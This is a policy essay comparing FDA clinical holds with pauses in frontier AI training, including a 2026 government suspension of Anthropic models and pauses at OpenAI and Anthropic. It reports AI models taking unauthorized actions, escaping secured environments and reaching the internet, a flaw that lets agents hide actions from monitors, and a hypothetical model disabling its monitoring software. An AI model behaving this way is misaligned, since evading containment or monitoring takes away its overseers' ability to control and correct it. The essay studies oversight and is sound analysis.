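Publicly announced clinical holds are not a representative sample of all holds, because a company with shareholders often has to announce a hold, while a university whose small study stops over a paperwork problem does not.

The length of a halt seems to depend a good deal on how long the missing evidence takes to produce. Novavax needed doctors to work out what was wrong with one person, and they concluded that the illness was unrelated to the vaccine. The companies developing tanezumab had to do new animal studies. A fixed maximum length would have been too long for Novavax and too short for tanezumab.

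### AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2020

On 6 September 2020 AstraZeneca paused vaccinations in its Covid-19 vaccine trials around the world because one volunteer had fallen ill. The volunteer, who had received the vaccine in Britain, had symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause paralysis. The trials had also paused briefly in July, when another British volunteer fell ill with what turned out to be multiple sclerosis.

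An independent committee reviewed the September case and advised Britain's medicines regulator that the trials there were safe to resume. The British trials restarted on 12 September, six days after the pause, and those in Brazil and South Africa followed within days. In the United States, where the trial had begun only at the end of August, FDA kept it on hold until 23 October, 47 days after the pause.

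Reuters reported that the American wait was longer because FDA wanted the British data in a different format and widened its inquiry to earlier trials of similar vaccines by the same University of Oxford scientists. Reformatting the data was an administrative step that did little for safety. The wider inquiry was more useful, because a nerve disorder in an earlier trial would have made it less likely that the new case was a coincidence.

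A rough calculation shows why the case was hard to judge. About 1,400 people a year develop transverse myelitis in the United States, or roughly four in a million. Some 18,000 people had received injections in the trials by mid-September. If follow-up averaged three months, chance alone would produce about 0.02 cases, so even one was surprising. But many other rare illnesses would also have stopped the trials. If there were 50 such illnesses, each equally rare, chance alone would produce about one case in total in the same group.

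More analysis of a single patient could not show whether the vaccine had caused the illness. According to the information sheet for British volunteers, independent reviewers had either judged the illnesses unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or been unable to tell for certain. The trials resumed without proof that the vaccine was harmless. In January 2022, after many millions of people had received it, the European Medicines Agency recommended listing transverse myelitis as a possible side effect.

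That doesn't make the restart a mistake. Regulators had to decide whether a rare and uncertain risk was reasonable for volunteers who knew about it, during a pandemic killing thousands of people a day. If they had required certainty, the trials might never have restarted, and no one would have had the larger numbers that eventually revealed the link.

### The gene therapy holds of 2002 and 2003

In the AstraZeneca case, regulators suspected a link but could not confirm it. In 2002 and 2003, FDA had to decide whether trials could restart when the treatment had very probably caused the harm.

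Doctors in Paris were treating boys born with a severe immune deficiency that is usually fatal in early childhood if untreated. They used a virus to insert a working gene into the boys' blood stem cells, and most of the boys developed a working immune system. In 2002 one of them developed a condition resembling leukaemia. That September the FDA put three similar American trials on hold. Its outside advisers met in October and thought such trials could go ahead with fuller warnings to parents and closer monitoring.

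A second boy then fell ill. On 14 January 2003 FDA extended the hold to 27 more trials, covering every active American study that used this type of virus to put genes into blood stem cells. None of the American patients was known to have leukaemia, but in both French boys the virus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive cancer growth, which suggested a danger in the method itself.

FDA's advisers met again in February, and from April the agency eased the halt and considered trials case by case. The conditions reflected each patient's other treatment options. Federal advisers recommended that boys with this immune deficiency receive gene therapy only if a bone marrow transplant had failed or no suitable donor was available. Researchers also had to tell families about the leukaemia and monitor patients' blood for signs that one altered cell was multiplying.

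These conditions confined the risk to children who had few other options and gave doctors a chance of catching leukaemia early, but none of them made the virus safer. A third French case emerged in January 2005, and FDA again halted the comparable American trials. Eventually five of the 20 boys treated in Paris and London developed leukaemia, and one died. Researchers later redesigned the virus to make it less likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

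The restart was still defensible for a child who would otherwise probably die. It would have been much harder to defend for patients with a good alternative, so a single condition for all 30 trials would have been too strict for some or too lax for others.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

In both medical cases, the public could later learn who had judged that work could resume and broadly why. This was less clear for an AI model halted in June 2026.

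On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

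The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American users, so as written it resembled a partial hold. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A partial halt works only if the company can separate the part that must stop from the rest. A hospital can stop only the high dose of a drug because it knows which patients are on it.

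The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details, and officials had offered only spoken evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The directive has not been published, and Perez notes that its legal basis was never stated.

Anthropic obeyed, while objecting that the weakness was narrow, that other public models had the same abilities, and that nobody had shown it a case in which harm resulted. It argued that almost no new model could be released if the government applied this standard to every developer. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

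Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these arguments, but it later offered some support for them. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, and when Anthropic repeated their work with older and less capable models, many could do the same things. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger, because anyone could have used another model. But Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, and the government did not publish a reply.

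Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the new version blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also mistakenly blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old version did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

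Access returned in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Anthropic continued to negotiate access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, which is short by the standards of clinical holds.

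The new classifier can explain why Fable 5 returned, but probably not why Mythos 5 did, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design. For Mythos 5, officials seem to have relied on who would be using it. That is a sensible condition for a dangerous tool, similar to limiting a risky gene therapy to certain patients. But outsiders have to infer this condition from the order of events.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, faster warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It presented these as commitments and did not say that the government had required them. A clinical hold letter would have made clear whether they were required, because it distinguishes the items a sponsor must satisfy from those that are only requests.

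The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It said that companies had no clear route of appeal and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but considered the White House's approach worse in some ways because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds under an established process.

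Its criticism of the missing standard and appeal is strong. Its suggestion that a formal system would make reasons public is weaker, because FDA does not normally publish hold letters either. However, FDA does give the sponsor of a held trial a written explanation, which the sponsor can use to plan the restart.

### What AI laws say about restarting

Perez describes the return of Fable 5 as a staged reopening based on evidence. Existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of reopening. None of the forty laws, standards and policies he surveyed fully explains when a stopped system may resume, how several parties should coordinate a stop, or what they must preserve during it.

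Because of this gap, a developer that withdrew a model at the European Commission's request would lack a full set of rules for bringing it back. An official who wanted to lift an order would also have no agreed evidence to cite, and might keep the order in place to avoid blame or lift it under pressure.

Preserved records also matter for the restart. If engineers deleted an AI agent's logs while shutting it down, nobody could later show why it had misbehaved or whether they had fixed the fault. Drug trials need records too, but hospitals already keep patients' records for other reasons.

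### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Companies that halt their own work also set the conditions for resuming it. Anthropic once set such a condition before any halt. According to Semafor, under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic could therefore have resumed training once it was certain.

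Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and adopted a more flexible approach. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company would no longer bind itself in advance.

Both points have some merit. A company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful rival, and probably no model could have met the standard of "certain". A pause under that rule might never have ended, which would have given Anthropic a strong reason to decide that the threshold had not been reached. But a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and competition was always going to be one of the difficulties. Anthropic could have replaced certainty with a more achievable test and kept the duty to stop.

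Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company would still judge when that point had come, but it no longer has a threshold set in advance that would require it to decide.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some of their work that year. In each case the company decided for itself when it was ready to continue:

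| Halt | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: training of models meant for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned training run | Validated safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk training environments | Manual review or updated monitoring tools | Most restarted by 31 August, some still paused then |
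| OpenAI, September: training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests and repairs | Restarted on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November: initial training of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | Due to start in January 2027 |

The August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI described the pauses as a temporary slowdown. They affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

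That resembles a Phase 1 trial, in which researchers learn from a small group before exposing a larger one. But almost any new test result could count as "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would act as its developers intended. A monitoring committee's charter would define which results were good enough, and OpenAI announced no such standard. Its September post *Path to Astra* dates the run's restart to 28 August.

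Fortune (2026) describes a more exact rule that OpenAI introduced at about the same time. The company's monitoring tools alert security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and the model's work pauses automatically if nobody can resolve the alert within that time. Because OpenAI set this condition in advance, the staff on duty don't have to choose to stop an expensive run, but they still have to judge what counts as resolving an alert.

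Anthropic's summer pauses came after its models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of these incidents to an outside company's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop.

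It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work until their teams met set exit criteria, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. These criteria resemble a hold letter more closely than anything else in the two companies' pauses, because each team had a list to finish before its engineers could return. But the criteria determined when engineers could resume building products, not whether a model was safe to train.

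### OpenAI's restart on 1 October

OpenAI's September pause is the most detailed example of how a company decided to resume. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error during training to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally.

OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its secured environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped some of them, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI said the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its systems for monitoring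 and shutting down models, and restarted training after an 11-day pause.

Trying to break the safeguards was a better test than checking that staff had installed them. But finding many flaws is a sign that others remain. One way to estimate how many is to have two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, there are probably about 60 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The teams have found 50 of them, so about ten remain. This assumes the teams search independently. If they were AI agents based on similar models, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate would be too low.

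In a review earlier in the year, two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several flaws that OpenAI had missed. They reported these on 22 October, including one flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). FDA also relies on documents that the sponsor prepares, but it can reject them before the trial restarts. OpenAI announced its restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

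OpenAI did change how it trains its frontier models, which now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. This works like a partial hold on the most dangerous part of the work. It also relies less on OpenAI's confidence in its monitoring, since a model without internet access has fewer ways to do harm outside the company.

OpenAI says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be. OpenAI could therefore end the restriction whenever it chooses. Restarting training also left unresolved the release of its latest model, which the company had postponed in September.

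Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the vagueness has a deeper cause, which is that there is no settled science for developing AI safely. As a result, she says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, each company weighs the evidence a little differently. This is a good reason not to expect precise numbers, but a company can still say in advance which tests it will run and who will review them.

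### Anthropic's delay to January 2027

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that it needed better security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

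Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, in the meantime, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights from theft, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. These steps show effort, but to judge whether Anthropic is ready, a reader would need to know how many serious problems remain and how many Anthropic would accept.

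The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might be between training runs and using its computers for something else. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

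Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October the company told prospective investors that it had recently chosen to delay a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The filing doesn't help anyone judge whether the company will restart at the right time.

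By January Anthropic will have reasons to hurry. It has had public shareholders since 19 November, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but an index change that day forced some funds to buy, so the rise may not show that investors accepted the delay.

METR's embedded team could reduce the doubt about the dates by confirming when training starts, and could report whether it agrees that Anthropic is ready. But to test readiness as FDA does, METR would need Anthropic's standard in writing before the January decision. Even then, Anthropic could go ahead if METR disagreed.

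## Where the comparison between drug trials and frontier AI holds and fails

METR could object to Anthropic's restart without being able to prevent it, whereas FDA can keep a trial on hold until it is satisfied. Before a government gives someone FDA's powers over AI, it needs to know whether the conditions that make them work in medicine also exist in AI. The argument that they do has six premises:

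1. Officials can define what they are halting.
2. They can measure its harm against a threshold.
3. Stopping the work ends people's exposure to the danger.
4. The company being overseen has reason to obey.
5. A mistaken halt costs less than a mistaken continuation.
6. Competent outsiders exist to make the decision.

One false premise would change what a halt body could do without defeating the whole argument. Even if nobody could measure the harm, the body could still stop work because a company had supplied too little information. But its orders would be useless, however good its evidence, if companies had no reason to obey.

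*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines several of these conditions. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power. He and Ezell describe the core of the FDA's system as required testing combined with a veto. They find that frontier AI fits this system poorly but could fit better with improved tests, new policies or changes in the industry.

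### Defining what to halt

A frontier model is much less fixed than a drug. The heart tablet that patients take in the trial is chemically the same as the one a pharmacy would later sell, and a new molecule needs a new filing with FDA. An AI developer can train its model further after release, and customers can connect it to software that lets it browse the web or run programs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can make a model more dangerous, so officials would have to decide which changes create a new product.

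Evidence about AI models is also weaker because the product keeps changing. Doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If one version of a model helps a criminal break into a bank's computers, regulators may not know whether the version released a month later would do the same.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI in stages, offers a way around much of this by regulating how a developer builds a model. It adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft. Any model that a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computing would go through four steps:

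1. Before training, the company describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its abilities will develop. The regulator authorises the run once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator monitors the run, and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) show how its abilities are developing. The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to meet each one.
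3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states how the company may use the model and which safety measures must continue.

A training run is easier to define than a finished model because it has a start date and a location. It also needs so much computing that Carpenter and Ezell think the companies supplying the computers might be able to detect it. The checkpoints give the regulator a reason to halt a run without proving harm if the model's abilities far exceed the company's estimates, because the company then does not understand what it is building.

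The computing threshold is the weakest part of the plan. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it may not separate safe models from dangerous ones, and it would go out of date. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then in three years they could match a model just above today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the new model would escape review. This concern is realistic, since a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently.

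A regulator could lower the threshold every year. It would find it harder to regulate models that customers modify after release, because a deployment card cannot control what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

### Measuring harm against a threshold

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it will occur. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with two kinds of ignorance about AI. Experts may name a danger but have no sound way to assign it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to imagine the danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials tested how financial institutions would cope with a severe shock, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

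The AI Now Institute, which convened experts on the FDA and AI to discuss the comparison, similarly thought that the FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models. Testers can check whether a product does a specific job safely, but it might be impossible to list in advance every harm the underlying model could cause.

Expert estimates of catastrophe do not fill the gap. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions whether such seemingly precise figures have a sound basis and argues for examining each path to disaster separately. The article disclaims any expertise in AI, but takeover estimates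 are indeed not based on a count of events like the deaths in a trial.

One reply is to set the threshold on something measurable that tends to accompany the danger. Drug regulators already do this with surrogate endpoints such as tumour shrinkage, which researchers can observe sooner than a change in survival. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that could serve as a surrogate for AI.

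The measure is log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates:

log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a score of 0.70 means about 50 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI's models could do at different scores:

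| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects important new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit based on this score and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour in a specified new way. This has an advantage over a risk estimate because a company can check its score during training without knowing what disaster to expect.

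But companies would first have to make their scores comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first scores 0.91, the second scores 0.70, because the same total is divided among more tokens. The second would seem closer to gaining new abilities even though it was no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. The score may also miss large improvements from later stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. And OpenAI calculates the score on a private collection of its own code, which rivals could not use unless OpenAI shared it.

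More fundamentally, surrogate measures can mislead. The drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients, and researchers found this out by counting deaths. A body with the power to halt AI development that relied on log-perplexity could not safely check its surrogate this way, because it would have to wait for the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### Whether stopping ends the exposure

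When a trial stops, patients stop taking the drug and most of the danger usually passes. The danger remained, for example, for the boys who developed leukaemia after gene therapy, because a hold could not remove the altered cells they had already received. But even then, a halted drug is unlikely to harm anyone new. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on the shelf, with little risk that someone will seize it and use it for something else.

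A thief who copies a halted model's weights can run it elsewhere. The model's dangers can also spread to people who never chose to use it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that a thief could instead take a company's methods and build a similar model, even if the company had never finished its own. Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it down. He objects to plans that let companies continue until an auditor finds a particular model unsafe. He compares such plans to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects.

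*Certified Safe* answers part of this objection by requiring security measures before training begins, so that a halted model would already be in protected storage. Theft would still be possible, but the regulator could check the storage before training produced a model worth stealing. There are also fewer copies to track when a halt comes during training.

A halt can end most of the exposure to one model if it comes early and the company's security is good, but it doesn't affect a model that another company is training.

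### Why a company would obey

A drug's sponsor obeys a clinical hold partly because it will need FDA approval to sell the drug. Its newest drugs are usually the most profitable, since patents protect them from competition. Even a rich company therefore depends on future approvals and, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, has a strong reason to behave well in front of the FDA.

Suppose a company could gain $1 billion by ignoring an order, and expects to earn $5 billion from its next product if the regulator approves it. Disobeying would lose the company money on average if it raised the chance of rejection by more than 20 percentage points. A regulator without the power to approve products cannot deter the company this way. The AI Now Institute calls control of the market FDA's "big stick" and says that AI companies face no equivalent barrier to selling their products.

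One study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research after approval. Some of the unfinished studies may have needed more time. But the result fits AI Now's view that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale, when the company still needs something from it.

The most direct way to give an AI regulator similar influence is to require a licence to release each frontier model. This would work well against a company that makes its money from customers, but less well against one that gains most from using a model privately, for instance to speed up its own research. To influence the second kind of company, the licence would also have to cover training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and internal use.

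Suppliers could enforce the rules too. If the law barred data centres from hosting an unauthorised training run, a company would need the regulator's permission to get enough computing power. The rule would be harder to enforce against a developer that owned its data centres, though the developer would still have to buy chips and electricity.

Insurers and customers might add pressure to obey a halt. Health insurers can decline to pay for a drug, and doctors can decline to prescribe it, which AI Now describes as a second line of defence when FDA is not strict enough. An AI company's insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model trained in defiance of a halt. How much that threat deters the company depends on how liable it would be for the harm. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), Amodei has said that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz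 agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damage from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay.

Amodei also puts some faith in reputation. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. This pressure may well encourage a company to publish a risk report, but it seems too weak to make one abandon an expensive training run.

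All of these incentives work only if the company cares about its future dealings with the regulator. A developer that thought its current model would put it permanently ahead might decide it would never need permission again. Drug companies rarely stand to gain so much more than they would lose by defying the regulator, so an AI regulator would also need some way to cut off a developer's computing power directly.

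### What a mistaken halt costs

Critics of an "FDA for AI" say that its supporters count the harm from dangerous products but not the harm from delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* appeared after Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said that the government might require advanced models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The article's main example is the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug that FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. It cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. It argues that officials have a reason to be too cautious because the public blames them for a drug's side effects but not for an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting.

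The article then compares the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model may be current. That comparison is misleading for a halt power because research and trials account for most of those years, while FDA has 30 days to review a new trial and 30 to answer a sponsor's complete response to a hold. But a delay of even a few months could take up much of a model's useful life, so an AI regulator would need to work faster than FDA.

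The article also objects that an approval system would protect large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits, from smaller competitors. Proposals that cover only developers with very high revenue or spending reduce this problem, although a newcomer would still have to wait once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. The article's other objection is that requiring approval before release could violate the First Amendment, because AI models produce speech. This objection seems stronger against blocking a chatbot's release than against stopping a training run that has not yet produced anything for the public.

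Some people fear that AI development would never recover from a halt. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter". In this view, a mistaken halt could deprive humanity of everything that advanced AI might have achieved. The argument has some force against a long, open-ended ban, but less against a pause of a few weeks in one company's training.

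Competition from abroad is a more serious difficulty. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, equally dangerous models might still come from developers the American government could not control. The Fable 5 directive affected only one company's models, and for only 19 days, so it offers little evidence about whether this would happen.

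*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. Chinese companies train models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation, and could steal American methods and weights. If American models were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would progress more slowly. This is plausible for a rival that is behind, but less so as the rival catches up and relies more on its own research.

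Others think Amodei's plan would slow AI far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long different measures would postpone dangerous or highly capable AI:

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build others | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks until the same point |
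| Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities |

These figures come from a model of AI progress with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. They are also based on the assumption that companies would apply the waiting periods to every improvement. The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

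If Lifland is roughly right, though, critics of halts should find short ones less alarming. A six-week delay that postpones dangerous abilities by only a few days probably postpones useful ones by little more. Researchers would have time to investigate a problem, and the public would lose little even if the worry proved mistaken.

People on both sides recognise that either halting AI development or failing to halt it could be a mistake. Westover lists a pause that lasts too long among the risks of relying on safety reviews, since an adversary might build powerful AI first. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators not to impose the harshest restrictions just because someone can imagine the end of the world. AI Now notes that policymakers have concentrated on AI's harms and have little clear evidence of its specific benefits. Without that evidence, a halt body cannot tell how much the public would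 lose from a mistaken halt.

### Consent

Trial participants have consented to their risks, but most people whom a frontier model might harm have not. A volunteer with heart disease may reasonably accept a one per cent risk of serious harm for a chance to live longer, but that doesn't entitle anyone to impose the same risk on a stranger.

A government cannot obtain consent from everyone in the world, and it regularly permits activities that endanger bystanders, such as flying aircraft over cities. Elected officials can accept some risks on the public's behalf, but only for their own citizens and only if they know what the risks are. The public has not consented to the harms of delay either, so a regulator cannot decide how cautious to be from the lack of consent alone.

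A frontier training run is less like the heart-tablet trial than like emergency research on patients who are unconscious or otherwise unable to consent. Researchers doing such work need FDA's written authorisation and a monitoring committee. They must also consult the communities where the trial will take place and tell them about the risks beforehand. By that comparison, an AI company should need explicit permission to begin, and a missed deadline by the regulator should not count as permission.

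### Finding competent outsiders

A regulator would face a shortage of experts who do not work for developers, and it would also need far more people than the small teams now inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to banking. Bank regulators see hundreds or even thousands of measurements from each large bank every quarter, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than banks, so regulating them would not require 60,000 inspectors, but frontier AI has nothing close to banking's supply of trained people or standard records.

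Expertise of this kind can grow out of regulation. Congress's first general drug law, passed in 1906, let the government remove dangerous products from sale but not require approval beforehand. Trial methods, statistics and FDA's powers then developed together over decades. AI Now credits FDA with creating much of the public's knowledge about drugs, because companies had to do and document research to get their products approved. An AI regulator could begin the same way, by requiring records and test results that outsiders could learn from.

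Medicine, however, learned partly from disasters. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and Congress passed a new drug law in 1938. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that this way of learning may not be available for AI, because society might not recover from the most severe failures.

Qualified people do move between companies and government. Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2021, led safety work at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. His experience would be valuable to a halt body, but a strict rule against ties to developers would exclude him.

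The FDA funds much of its drug review from company fees, and AI Now warns that having to account to those companies for its budget gives them influence over the agency. A legislature could charge AI developers similar fees without letting them negotiate how the regulator spends the money.

### A worrying result halfway through training

A hypothetical case tests all six premises together. An American company is 50 days into a 100-day training run. A government body that can halt the run tests a saved copy of the model on 1,000 simulated office tasks, and in 60 of them it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The company's previous model did so in 10 at the same stage. A foreign company about four months behind is training a similar model, which the body cannot stop.

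The body can easily define what to halt by naming the run, the data centre and every saved copy of the model. The order would also have to cover smaller projects elsewhere in the company that use those copies, or engineers could continue much of the work under another name.

The body can measure how often a model attacks its monitoring, but not how dangerous the model is. If the two models were equally likely to attack, chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as 60 to 10 (the z-score is about 6). But these are attempts in a simulation, and nobody knows how much they raise the probability of a disaster outside it. The company might argue, perhaps correctly, that the model is unfinished and that later training will remove the behaviour. The body would be in a stronger position if it had announced before the run that any rate above, say, 3 per cent would stop training until someone had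 explained it.

The company can stop the computers within minutes. If it then moves the saved copies to secure storage, that mostly ends the danger from this model but doesn't change the danger from the foreign one.

Whether the company obeys a halt depends on what it needs from the body that orders it. If idle computers cost $5 million a day, a six-week halt costs $210 million. If the company expected to earn billions from the model and needed the body's permission to release it, it would probably accept that loss. If it didn't need permission, it would weigh the loss against a fine and bad publicity.

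The cost of a mistake is where the rival makes the most difference. Let p be the probability that continuing the run leads to a disaster, H the cost of that disaster and D the cost of the delay. Some of those disasters would happen anyway, because the rival would cause them, so let f be the share that a halt would actually prevent. Let q be the extra probability of an equally bad disaster because the rival gains ground. A halt is worthwhile if:

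p × f × H > D + q × H

Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as costly as the delay:

| Situation | A halt is worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|
| No rival (f = 1, q = 0) | 0.1 per cent |
| A halt prevents one disaster in ten (f = 0.1, q = 0) | 1 per cent |
| The same, but the rival's progress adds half a percentage point of risk (q = 0.005) | 6 per cent |

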